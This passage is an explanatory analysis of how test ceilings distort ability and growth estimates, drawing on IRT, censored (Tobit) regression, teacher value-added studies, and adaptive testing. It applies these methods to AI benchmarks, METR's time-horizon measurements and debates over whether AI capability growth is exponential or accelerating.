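To check, Choi simulated answers from the two-parameter model, keeping the items the same and making the population increasingly able until about a quarter of the examinees had perfect scores. Choi then compared the estimated and true order of the top 20% using rank correlation, where 1 means the orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

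| Examinees with perfect scores | Rank correlation in the top 20%, IRT | Rank correlation in the top 20%, bounded scale | Distinct estimates in the top 20%, IRT / bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 | 369 / 368 |
| 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 113 / 113 |
| 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 | 43 / 43 |

The rank correlation fell by about half under both models, and the two models' correlations never differed by as much as 0.01. The last column explains why they were so close. Everyone with a perfect score has the same pattern of answers, so any model must give them all the same estimate. Changing the scale changes the value of that estimate, but it can't rank the people who share it.

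Choi generated the simulated answers from an IRT model, which favors IRT. The bounded scale could therefore have a small advantage in other data that the simulation doesn't show, but the argument about identical answers holds regardless of how the data arise.

A bounded scale can even hide the problem. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives a perfect scorer an infinite ability, which is obviously unusable, but the bounded version gives exactly 1, which looks like complete mastery. In another of Choi's simulations, with 20 items, the perfect scorers had true abilities between 0.81 and 0.99, and maximum likelihood rated all of them at 1. The usual standard error formula makes this worse because it approaches zero at the top of the bounded scale, which suggests near-perfect precision.

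Choi found the same problem in 1,000 people's real answers to five questions from the Law School Admission Test. For the 298 people who got all five right, estimated ability was 0.67 by the posterior mean, 0.75 by the posterior mode and 1 by maximum likelihood. A report could truthfully give any of these figures as the proportion of mastery they had reached.

The bounded model did better than IRT in one comparison near the ceiling. Choi used each model to predict a person's expected share of correct answers across an item bank. For a very able population that had taken the whole bank, the typical error was 6.8 percentage points with the bounded model and 9.4 with IRT. Choi attributes the gap to the priors, because a normal prior can pull a high ability much further down than a prior confined to the range from 0 to 1. The plain percentage of correct answers, which uses no prior, had a smaller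 error than either model, at 5.4 points.

A score near the maximum is therefore good evidence of how a test-taker would do on more items of the same kind. Livingston similarly distinguishes two ways of reporting a perfect score. If the score describes performance on a standard set of items, there is little uncertainty, because the person would probably get nearly all of those right too. There is much more uncertainty if the score describes ability, and only a harder test would show how high that ability is.

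Suppose the test-taker who passed all ten items of difficulty 0 then fails an item of difficulty 4. The maximum-likelihood estimate becomes 3.34, with no prior or deduction. The estimate is still rough, with a standard error of 1.3, but the failure provides evidence against very high abilities, which the ten passes could not. IRT correctly describes how little a perfect score reveals about ability, but it needs results from harder items to supply the missing information.

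## How do studies of pupils' growth deal with tests that are too easy?

Schools often measure growth by testing the same pupils every year, and some pupils reach the top of the scale before the study ends. Take a pupil whose true scores over four years are 80, 90, 100 and 110, on a test with a maximum of 100. The school records 80, 90, 100 and 100. If a researcher fits a straight line by least squares, each score counts in proportion to its distance in years from the middle of the period, and the slope is

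(−1.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 + 1.5 × 100) / 5 = 7

The pupil gained 10 points a year, but the line fitted to the recorded scores rises by only 7 points a year. Another year of testing would make the estimate worse. The pupil's true score would be 120, but the school would record the test's maximum of 100 for the third time, and the slope would fall to 5.

### How a ceiling bends a growth curve

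Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008) measured this distortion with simulations in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*. They generated scores for 200 people on five occasions. The average score rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5, and each person had their own starting level and growth rate, which were unrelated. The researchers then lowered every score above a chosen ceiling to that ceiling and fitted an ordinary growth model that ignored the ceiling. They did this 500 times for each ceiling.

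| Ceiling | People at the ceiling on the last occasion | Estimated growth (true value 5) | Estimated correlation between start and growth (true value 0) | Studies that correctly chose a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.01 | 0.00 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 17.6% | 4.75 | −0.24 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 28.9% | 4.52 | −0.41 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 42.6% | 4.16 | −0.60 | 0% |

With the mildest ceiling, the estimated growth was only 5% too low. But in about two thirds of the simulated studies, a standard statistical test indicated a curve rather than the true straight line. A ceiling that barely changes the estimated average growth rate can therefore make steady growth appear to slow. It can also make the best performers look like slow learners, because their scores start high and have less room to rise.

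Wang and colleagues advise caution once more than 20% of people reach the ceiling in any round of testing. Their results suggest a lower threshold, since the mildest ceiling in their study affected fewer than 18%.

They also tried two simple repairs, and neither worked. Deleting everyone who ever reached the ceiling removed mostly high scorers, so the estimated starting level became too low. Treating scores at the ceiling as missing failed because the usual methods for missing data assume that a score's own value doesn't affect whether it is missing, and here only high scores were missing.

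### Censored regression

Both repairs throw away something the researcher knows, which is that the true score is at least as high as the maximum. Censored regression uses that knowledge. Its other name, Tobit regression, comes from the economist James Tobin, who introduced it in 1958. The method searches for the line that makes all the recorded scores most probable, but it calculates the likelihood of a score at the maximum differently from the rest:

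- Below the maximum: likelihood = (1/σ) × φ((score − prediction) / σ)
- At the maximum: likelihood = 1 − Φ((maximum − prediction) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The first formula gives a higher value the closer the line passes to the score. The second gives the probability that the true score is at or above the maximum, so its value never falls as the line gets higher.

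Suppose σ is 5 points and the line predicts 110 for the pupil's fourth year. Ordinary regression treats the recorded 100 as a ten-point error. Censored regression uses the probability of scoring 100 or more, which is 97.7%, so the recorded score fits the prediction very well. The line with a slope of 7 fits worse in the third year, when its prediction of 96 gives only a 21% chance of reaching the maximum.

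In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, a growth model with this correction estimated growth at 5.00 under all three ceilings. It also recovered the straight line and the absence of a correlation. The estimates were slightly less precise under the lowest ceiling, with a standard deviation across the simulated studies of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for scores without a ceiling. However, the simulations favoured the correction because the scores had exactly the normal distribution it assumes.

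The researchers then applied both models to real memory tests. They used data from 608 adults who had heard a list of 12 words four times and tried to recall it after each reading. On the fourth attempt, 44% of those aged 19 to 39 remembered all 12 words, compared with 16% of those aged 60 and over. The models disagreed about which group had improved most:

| Age | Words gained, ordinary model | Words gained, censored model |
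|---|---|---|
| 19–39 | 3.57 | 4.30 |
| 40–59 | 3.87 | 4.25 |
| 60–97 | 3.81 | 3.96 |

Wang and colleagues find the second set of results more reasonable, and warn that the first could suggest that young adults learn less well than old ones. But the data don't firmly support the new order either, because the youngest group's lead over the oldest in the censored model is only about 1.4 times its standard error. A longer word list would have settled the question more directly.

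### What the correction takes for granted

In the four-score example, censored regression gives the right answer of 10 points a year, but on very little evidence. It treats both recorded 100s as "100 or more", which leaves two exact scores, 80 and 90. The best-fitting line runs through those two and continues upwards. The school would have recorded the same four scores, and the method would have given the same estimate, if the pupil had stopped improving at 100 or had sped up, with true scores of 80, 90, 105 and 130. The estimated growth rate above the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that the earlier trend continued.

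The correction also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If true scores have a long upper tail but the model uses a normal curve, its estimates of how far the top scorers are above the maximum will be wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest using a more suitable distribution, such as a Weibull for response times. That is good advice when researchers know the right shape from other data, but they can't learn it from the scores at the ceiling.

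A third assumption is that pupils can have more of the measured skill than the maximum score shows. A child who knows every answer in the ten-times table has no more of it to learn, so a full score is the true score and not a lower limit. Wang and colleagues distinguish this limit on performance from a ceiling effect, in which a person's ability exceeds what the test can measure. Applying censored regression to the multiplication scores would produce estimates of progress that the children could not have made.

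Studies with only two tests need still more assumptions. In *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, Wang and Li (2025) extend the method to scores from before and after a course. A pupil with full marks both times has a recorded gain of zero, although their true gain could be large. Wang and Li treat both scores as censored and allow them to be correlated, since a pupil who did well on one test probably did well on the other. To make the calculation possible, they must also assume that measurement errors are equally large on the two tests.

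Many researchers make no correction. Wang and Li cite a review of psychological and educational studies. In that review, more than 57% of the articles that used t-tests to compare groups ignored ceilings and floors, as did 70% of those that used analysis of variance, a related method for comparing several groups.

### Tests on which hardly anyone gets full marks

Censored regression has a more basic problem with school tests, because scores usually bunch below the maximum instead of exactly at it. Coe (2025) examined a commercial reading test that 1,254 pupils in 23 English schools took in Year 6, at age ten or eleven. Only six pupils got full marks, yet the scores were clearly crowded towards the top. Censored regression would correct only those six scores and leave the other 1,248 unchanged.

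To reproduce this crowding in a simulation, Coe had to aim all 50 questions at the bottom half of the ability range. Pupils in the top quarter then had a 78% to 100% chance of getting each question right. A pupil with a 95% chance on every question would average 47.5 marks but get all 50 right only 8% of the time. So a test can be far too easy for its best pupils even if few of them get a perfect score.

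Coe gives the example of a pupil who scores 45 out of 50 in the autumn and 48 at the end of the year. If all the questions were equally hard, the Rasch model would treat this three-mark rise as the same gain in ability as an 11-mark rise from 25 to 36. In one analysis, Coe compared the highest- and lowest-attaining Year 6 classes and found that, if both made equal real progress, the top classes would gain only 64% as many marks as the bottom classes.

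State tests in the United States are similarly easy. Ho and Yu, in *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, collected 504 score distributions from 14 state testing programmes in 2010 and 2011, covering more than 31 million test results. Of these, 174 were in raw marks, before any rescaling. All 174 had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, and the average pupil earned more than 55% of the marks on every test.

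The other 330 distributions were of scores that the states had rescaled with IRT. They were generally more symmetrical, which makes a ceiling harder to notice but doesn't remove it. On a test of 50 equally hard questions, an increase from 48 to 49 correct answers moves a pupil about nine times as far along the IRT scale as an increase from 25 to 26. Rescaling therefore spreads out the crowded top scores but leaves wide gaps between them. Coe found the same gaps when he rescaled his simulated scores. Ho and Yu recommend checking how many distinct scores a distribution contains, because some ceilings that are obvious on a graph hardly affect the distribution's symmetry.

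### Why teacher rankings can survive a ceiling

Some school systems judge teachers by value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' scores compared with what those pupils' earlier results would predict. Teachers of able classes worry that a test's ceiling leaves their pupils' scores no room to rise.

Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, tested how much test ceilings affect estimates of teachers' value-added by imposing simulated ceilings on pupils' scores and estimating value-added again. The estimates hardly changed over a wide range of ceilings. They changed substantially only when the ceiling became as severe as on a minimum-competency test, which most pupils should pass easily.

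Resch and Isenberg (2018), in *How do Test Scores at the Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*, likewise found that under normal conditions a teacher could get a high estimate even if many pupils had started with full marks, because value-added compares pupils with others who had the same earlier score. If pupils who got 50 out of 50 last year average 46 this year, partly because some had been lucky, a teacher whose former top scorers average 49 is three marks above expectation.

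If a test out of 50 is so easy that last year's top scorers average 49.8 on it, none of them can beat that expected score by more than 0.2 marks. A weak teacher's pupils will probably get nearly full marks too, so that teacher's estimate will be only slightly below zero. When Resch and Isenberg simulated a low ceiling, the estimates for teachers of high-achieving pupils moved towards the middle of the ranking rather than the bottom, so good teachers of these pupils were rated too low and weak ones too high.

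An earlier version of the study, *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?* (2014), used data from a large urban school district and found that shrinkage increased as the ceiling got lower. Scores at the bottom of the scale were more informative, because pupils with the lowest possible score in one year tended to score at or near the bottom in other years.

Coe's result looks worse for teachers of able classes because he compared the marks that different classes gained, whereas Resch and Isenberg compared pupils with similar starting scores. If an easy test lowers every high achiever's gain by five marks, comparisons among those pupils are unaffected, but their average measured growth is five marks too low. The reassuring results on value-added therefore don't carry over to growth rates, because a ceiling can badly distort estimates of how much pupils learned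 even when it leaves the ranking of their teachers almost intact.

Later work also gives reasons to doubt the rankings of teachers and schools. In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025) scored each of 18 education datasets in several ways, using the same pupils' answers each time. The scores were highly correlated, yet the percentile ranks of teachers and schools varied by more than 20 points on average, and more than half of the teachers or schools landed in different quarters of the ranking depending on the method.

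The choice of scale matters more when a test has a severe ceiling. *Sensitivity of School-Performance Ratings to Scaling Decisions* compared two ways of scaling the tests behind a ranking of 1,243 schools. Switching scales moved schools by 50 to 132 places on average, depending on the rating scheme, and put between 7% and 45% of schools in a different performance band. The changes were larger on tests with severe ceilings, mainly because the two scales assigned different values to a perfect score.

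### Giving able pupils harder questions

These difficulties are good reasons to change the test instead of the analysis. A medical study of patients' questionnaires, *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, found that a version of Tobit regression for repeated measurements could recover the true effects, but only under specific assumptions. It argued that "design trumps analysis in most scenarios", so it recommended choosing a measure without a ceiling where possible.

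An adaptive test chooses questions for each pupil individually. It usually begins with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the pupil's ability and picks the unused question that would be most informative at that level. Pupils who keep answering correctly get harder questions until they get some wrong. The test can stop after a fixed number of questions or when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough.

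Many state tests concentrate their questions around the pass mark, since they mainly serve to decide who has reached the required standard. Woodworth, Lo and colleagues, in *The Impact of Selection of Student Achievement Measurement Instrument*, compared this design with tests that match questions to each pupil's ability, and found smaller measurement errors with the matched questions. The improvement can be large for able pupils, since questions far below their level provide little information about them.

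Schools can also give able pupils a test made for older ones. Since the 1970s, American talent searches have offered the SAT, a university entrance test, to 12- and 13-year-olds who score near the top on tests for their own age. Children with similar scores on the easier test often get widely different scores on the SAT. However, a 12-year-old may get a question wrong only because nobody has taught them the topic yet. The school also needs a common scale to compare the result with the pupil's earlier scores.

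A harder test can distinguish patterns of growth that censored regression can't. In the last two years, the pupil in the four-score example could take a test with the same scale but a maximum of 150. The pupil would then score 100 and 110 if growth continued, 100 and 100 if it stopped, and 105 and 130 if it sped up. Censored regression would have estimated ten points a year in all three cases, because it relies on an assumption about the trend where the harder test provides two more measurements.

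### Adaptive tests for language models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to AI. They took the published answers of 102 language models to six benchmarks, including MMLU, and fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark to estimate every question's difficulty and slope. Their software tests a new model one question at a time, choosing the most informative question at the current estimate of the model's ability, and uses a prior to keep that estimate finite.

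They tried the method on six other language models, using 61 to 94 saved copies of each from successive stages of its training. A model normally improves as training continues, so a good benchmark should give later copies higher scores. They measured this with the rank correlation between the copies' order in training and their scores. To separate the effect of IRT from that of adaptive testing, they also calculated IRT scores from randomly chosen questions.

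| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, share correct | Random questions, IRT score | Adaptive questions, IRT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Choosing questions adaptively accounted for almost all of the improvement with ten questions, while IRT scoring accounted for about two thirds of it with 500. Hofmann and colleagues use this correlation as their measure of saturation, but it also depends on chance variation. The correlation for the share of correct answers was 0.47 when calculated from ten random questions and 0.79 when calculated from 500, even though answering more questions doesn't raise a benchmark's ceiling. Some of the advantage of adaptive testing in the table must therefore come from less noise rather than a higher ceiling.

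Their results on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, are more direct evidence about saturation. During the last 30% of training, the share of questions that the model OLMo2-7B answered correctly fluctuated without a clear rise, but its IRT score from adaptive questions kept rising to the end. The benchmark still contained useful hard questions, but their effect on the percentage was too small to see among the many easy ones.

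Adaptive selection also picked fewer faulty questions. An average of 0.75 out of 100 random MMLU questions had a wrong answer in the key, compared with 0.01 out of 100 adaptive ones. Stronger models aren't much more likely than weaker ones to give the wrong answer in the key, so these questions often have shallow slopes, and the software rarely selects questions like that. In 2026, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applied the same method to safety benchmarks, where it can reduce how many questions a developer has to run.

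The method still can't measure ability far above the hardest questions in its pool. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the IRT model effectively gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models solved. A new model better than all 102 will soon reach these questions, which the software can't rank by difficulty. If the new model answers them all correctly, the prior determines its score.

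Faulty questions may also be a bigger problem for very strong models. The models in the experiment were fairly small, and the software could choose from many sound questions near their ability. For a very strong model, the software has to choose from the few questions that other models failed, and some of those are hard only because the answer key is wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found serious flaws in many of the hard problems it examined.

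Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the IRT model regularly with results from newer language models. Refitting can distinguish the difficulty of the hardest questions as long as the newer models pass some and fail others. Once the best models pass every sound question in the pool, someone has to write harder ones.

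## Can the growth rate still be estimated near the ceiling?

A school test's maximum score makes students' growth look too slow, but METR's method doesn't cap a model's time horizon. Its curve can place the horizon far beyond the longest task in the suite, and an error in that extrapolation can make growth look either too fast or too slow.

Suppose a company releases five models four months apart, with true horizons of 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. The horizon doubles with every release, so the true doubling time is four months. To fit a line, we count how many doublings each model is above the first (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4) and weight each count by the model's distance in time from the middle release:

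(−2 × 0 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 1 doubling per release

Suppose METR measures the first four horizons correctly and gets the last one wrong by a factor of four. If it estimates 96 hours, the last count becomes 6, the slope rises to 1.4 and the fitted doubling time is 4/1.4 = 2.9 months. If it estimates six hours, the last count becomes 2, the slope falls to 0.6 and the doubling time is 6.7 months. An error of this size is plausible near the top of a suite, since the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate.

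The same mistake affects the estimated growth rate much less when the series is longer. With 11 models released over 40 months, a fourfold error in the last horizon gives a doubling time of 3.7 months if the horizon is too high, or 4.4 months if it is too low. This is why METR's estimate of the growth rate since 2019 has hardly changed, while its estimates for recent years have changed a lot.

### Drop, keep or censor?

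An analyst who distrusts the fifth estimate can leave that model out or use the estimate anyway. A third option is to enter only "above 16 hours", the limit of what METR considers reliable on TH1.1, and fit the line with the censored regression that education researchers use for full marks. In the five-model example, the choice has these effects:

| Entry for the fifth model | Fitted doubling time |
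|---|---|
| 24 hours (the true value) | 4.0 months |
| 96 hours | 2.9 months |
| 6 hours | 6.7 months |
| Exactly 16 hours | 4.5 months |
| Left out | 4.0 months |
| "Above 16 hours" | 3.8 months |

The last row assumes that horizons typically lie half a doubling from the trend line. Entering 16 hours repeats the school's mistake, and the error grows with every model that reaches the cap. If a sixth model had a true horizon of 48 hours and was also entered as 16, the fitted doubling time would rise to 5.5 months.

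Leaving out the fifth model and censoring it both work well here, but only because growth in the example is steady. If growth had sped up and the fifth model had a horizon of 96 hours, the two methods would still give doubling times of 4.0 and 3.8 months. The trend through the first four models already predicts 24 hours for the fifth, so learning that its horizon is above 16 hours adds very little. A lower limit changes the estimated rate substantially only when it is higher than the trend predicts. With longer tasks, METR might have established that the fifth model's horizon was above 48 hours, and censored regression would then give a doubling time of 3.2 months.

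Both methods have other weaknesses. Dropping every model measured above 16 hours tends to keep models whose measurements were too low by chance and discard those whose measurements were too high, which makes growth look too slow. Dropping every model released after a chosen cut-off date is safer. Censoring protects only against overestimates. If METR measures a model with a true time horizon of 24 hours at six hours, an analyst will have no reason to enter it as "above 16".

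Another option is to keep every model but give less weight to those with uncertain horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that this weighting hardly affected the trend. But the newest model in that study was o3, whose horizon of under two hours was far shorter than the longest tasks.

A lower limit on a model's time horizon gives only an upper limit on the doubling time, as METR's results show. On TH1.1, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes when it came out in April 2025. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, about 387 days later. If Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, that was at least about three doublings above o3's, so the doubling time between the two models was at most 130 days. That would be good evidence against the old seven-month rate.

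However, 16 hours is the point above which METR distrusts its measurements, and the true horizon could be lower. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. If the safe lower limit for Mythos Preview were eight hours, the same calculation would allow a doubling time of up to 195 days, which is the long-run rate.

### How the rate changed with the tasks

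METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026 was an accidental experiment on how much the growth rate depends on the suite. METR ran 14 of its 33 models again and compared the trends:

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (hybrid) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two long-run estimates share their oldest data points, and the hybrid line fits slightly less well than the old one. METR gives 95% intervals for the doubling times since 2023 (129 to 211 days on TH1, 107 to 161 on TH1.1) but none for those since 2024, which are based on the fewest models.

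The ceiling explains only part of the change in growth rate between TH1 and TH1.1, because the horizons of the older models also changed. Those of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while o3's rose by 29%, GPT-5's by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%. GPT-5 was released about 29 months after the first version of GPT-4. Between these two models, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 138 minutes on TH1, doubling every 188 days, and from 3.5 to 214 minutes on TH1.1, doubling every 148 days. Half of the additional growth comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4 and half from the higher one for GPT-5.

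METR also switched to different software for running the models and checked whether this had caused the changes. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse with the new software, and o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same with either software, at 116 and 119 minutes. The switch therefore can't explain why o3's horizon rose.

METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It added tasks as they passed its quality checks, without a strict rule for which kinds to include, so what it was measuring changed a little. METR considers the new suite better and the change worth accepting.

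The new rate since 2023 is within the old interval, but this is less reassuring than it seems because TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks. The bootstrap shows how much the rate would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. As METR acknowledges, two suites with so many tasks in common should agree more closely than the interval suggests.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and another's by a similar amount. The reasons included results for new models and the switch to TH1.1, so part of the revision came from a change in how capability was measured.

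### Is the trend really exponential?

A doubling time makes sense only if the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. METR compared that assumption with two others:

- Linear: horizon = a + b × time. The horizon gains the same number of minutes every year.
- Exponential: horizon = a × 2^(time / doubling time). It doubles at regular intervals.
- Hyperbolic: horizon = a / (end date − time). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite on the end date.

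The exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than the other two. The straight line failed because horizons grew slowly at first and then much faster. A line from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would put GPT-4 at 73 minutes in March 2023, but its horizon on TH1 was about five minutes.

METR also rejects a logistic trend, in which growth slows and the horizon levels off. (This curve is over calendar time, unlike the logistic curve METR fits to each model's successes and failures.) The early part of such a trend looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can completely change the estimated maximum horizon.

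In February 2026, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* fitted a logistic trend to METR's time-horizon data. It concluded that recent progress lay on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, but left open whether progress would level off. A logistic curve is steepest at half its maximum, so if that point was at about five hours, near the longest horizons METR had then published for Anthropic's models, the curve would level off near ten hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of more than ten hours for Opus 4.6, although the uncertainty interval extended down to 5.3 hours.

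The fit also minimised squared errors in the horizon rather than its logarithm, so predicting six hours for a model with a five-hour horizon counts as a larger error than predicting 40 minutes for one with a four-minute horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is more than ten times as large as the first. A fit in hours therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. If two curve shapes are fitted on different scales, the comparison between them will partly reflect the choice of scale.

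Growth is steady in the five-model example, but one bad estimate near the ceiling that moves the average rate by 40% can make growth appear to accelerate sharply or reverse. If we fit a parabola to the logarithms instead of a straight line, and the last horizon is estimated at 96 hours instead of 24, the doubling time seems to fall from 16 months at the first release to 1.6 months at the fifth. If the last horizon is estimated at six hours, the same kind of fit gives a curve that is already falling by the fifth release.

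*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that time horizons grow hyperbolically when measured relative to human reliability. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so if a model's success rate falls more slowly than theirs, the task length at which people become more reliable than the model can become infinite. The author accepts that METR's horizon, which uses a fixed success rate, is probably exponential, and concedes that the human data aren't good enough for an accurate forecast. The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on how often people fail long tasks, and METR's professionals had an incentive to give up on them.

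### The Bayesian reanalysis

The most direct test of the trend's shape is *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It combines METR's two stages, estimating the horizons and fitting the trend line, in one item response model. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, plus a random amount, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Each AI model has an ability, and these abilities follow a trend over release dates.

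Combining the stages helps near a ceiling. When a model passes almost everything, its results give little evidence about how high its ability is, so the estimate also relies on the trend, much as the estimate for a pupil with full marks relies on a prior distribution. The drawback is that the estimate for the newest model then depends partly on the shape the analyst assumed for the trend, just as the pupil's depends partly on the assumed prior.

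The author tried four shapes for the trend in ability. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic means that growth keeps accelerating. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. On TH1.1, all four predicted the models' passes and failures about equally well, but they gave very different dates for longer horizons:

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon |
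|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never |

Apart from the saturating curve, the average dates for reaching a one-month horizon are within ten months of each other. For a 125-year horizon, a threshold that matters in some forecasts of automated programming, the gap grows to two and a half years. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months, close to METR's 131 days. The other curve shapes have no single doubling time.

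The power law bent upwards, so the author concluded that the data don't support growth slower than exponential. The saturating curve can still fit because an S-shaped curve also bends upwards in its first half. The author also tried a trend that becomes infinite on a fixed date, but METR's results contained almost no information about that date, so the estimate hardly moved from the date assumed at the start.

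These results make sense given the ceiling. Different trends can predict similar horizons for models from 2023 to 2025, whose horizons METR measured fairly well, and diverge only for the newest models. If one trend predicts seven hours for Opus 4.6 and another predicts 14, METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contains both. Two or three horizons measured that loosely aren't enough to tell which trend is right. All the intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the author treated human times as exact.

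A METR researcher replied that the other shapes would probably fit badly if the author included the models from 2019 onwards, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. The author then combined TH1 and TH1.1 and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the longer series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. The author preferred using only the recent data, since earlier models may be a poor guide to growth after the kink. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it leaves so few models that it's hardly surprising that several curves fit.

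According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons were also about ten times too long. For the newest model, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and five minutes for a random task. METR's staff disputed the comparison because their curve already reflects differences in difficulty.

The choice of definition affects the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. Switching from an average task to a random one delays the projected date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the trend. The doubling time on the straight-line trend stays the same because every model's horizon shrinks by the same factor.

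### Did growth speed up in 2024?

The most important question for forecasters is whether the kink means that growth sped up in 2024. If it did, they should extrapolate the recent rate instead of the rate since 2019. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year, while one of 3.5 months multiplies it by almost 11.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the release of TH1.1, argues for the faster rate. In METR's original study, the gap between o3 and the long-run line would have had a 0.6% probability if growth had been steady. TH1.1 gave an even shorter doubling time for recent models. The post also cites Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, on which progress became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. The index is useful support because companies concentrate on coding, so a suite of coding tasks might exaggerate their progress.

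The post attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. Companies could expand this training very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power, so the author expected growth to return to the seven-month rate in 2026 or 2027, once that share became large. Even then, two years at the faster rate would have left horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend.

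Estimates of the recent growth rate depend heavily on the start date. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and judged progress to be somewhat faster than before but not much faster. On TH1.1, the horizon doubled in the seven weeks between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Over the next seven months, it rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 320 for Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 158 days. A trend line that starts just before o3 will therefore be much steeper than one that starts at o3.

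Readers of *METR Time Horizons* raised a better objection, based on the 80% horizon, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly until o3, and then return to its old slope. One reader noted that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had attracted attention, lay almost exactly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. The author agreed that this looked like a break from the earlier pattern, in which the two horizons had grown together. A friend of the author took this as a sign that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons, and another reader said that a METR staff member had expressed the same view.

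The 80% horizon is well within the suite's range of task lengths, so the ceiling affects it less. But Barry's study for METR showed that failures on easy tasks lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. The 50% chart therefore probably exaggerates recent growth, and the 80% chart probably understates it. With the shared slope, which puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours, the doubling time since o3 is just under five months. That is slower than the headline rate but still faster than doubling every seven months.

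Another objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. In METR's data, for example, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder as the time they take humans rises from two to 30 minutes.

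Horizons passed through this range during 2024. On TH1, they rose from nine minutes for GPT-4o in May to 39 minutes for o1 in December, doubling every 99 days. Some of that speed probably reflects the tasks. That explanation doesn't apply to 2025, because the best models' horizons were already above 30 minutes, where difficulty again rises steadily with the time humans need.

A lasting speed-up would look less likely if both horizons returned to the seven-month rate on a suite with enough long tasks, or if timed human attempts showed that METR had overestimated how long its longest tasks take. A twofold overestimate would be enough to explain the whole speed-up since o3, as the earlier comparison of Opus 4.6 with o3 showed. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust, but didn't test for an error that affects only long tasks.

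The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not appeared by late 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months on TH2, METR's newest suite. There is also evidence of a second speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before. This was measured on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, so TH1.1's shortage of long tasks doesn't affect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to three times the earlier rate and dates the start of the comparison period to March 2024. The second speed-up is therefore measured against the faster pace that followed the first.

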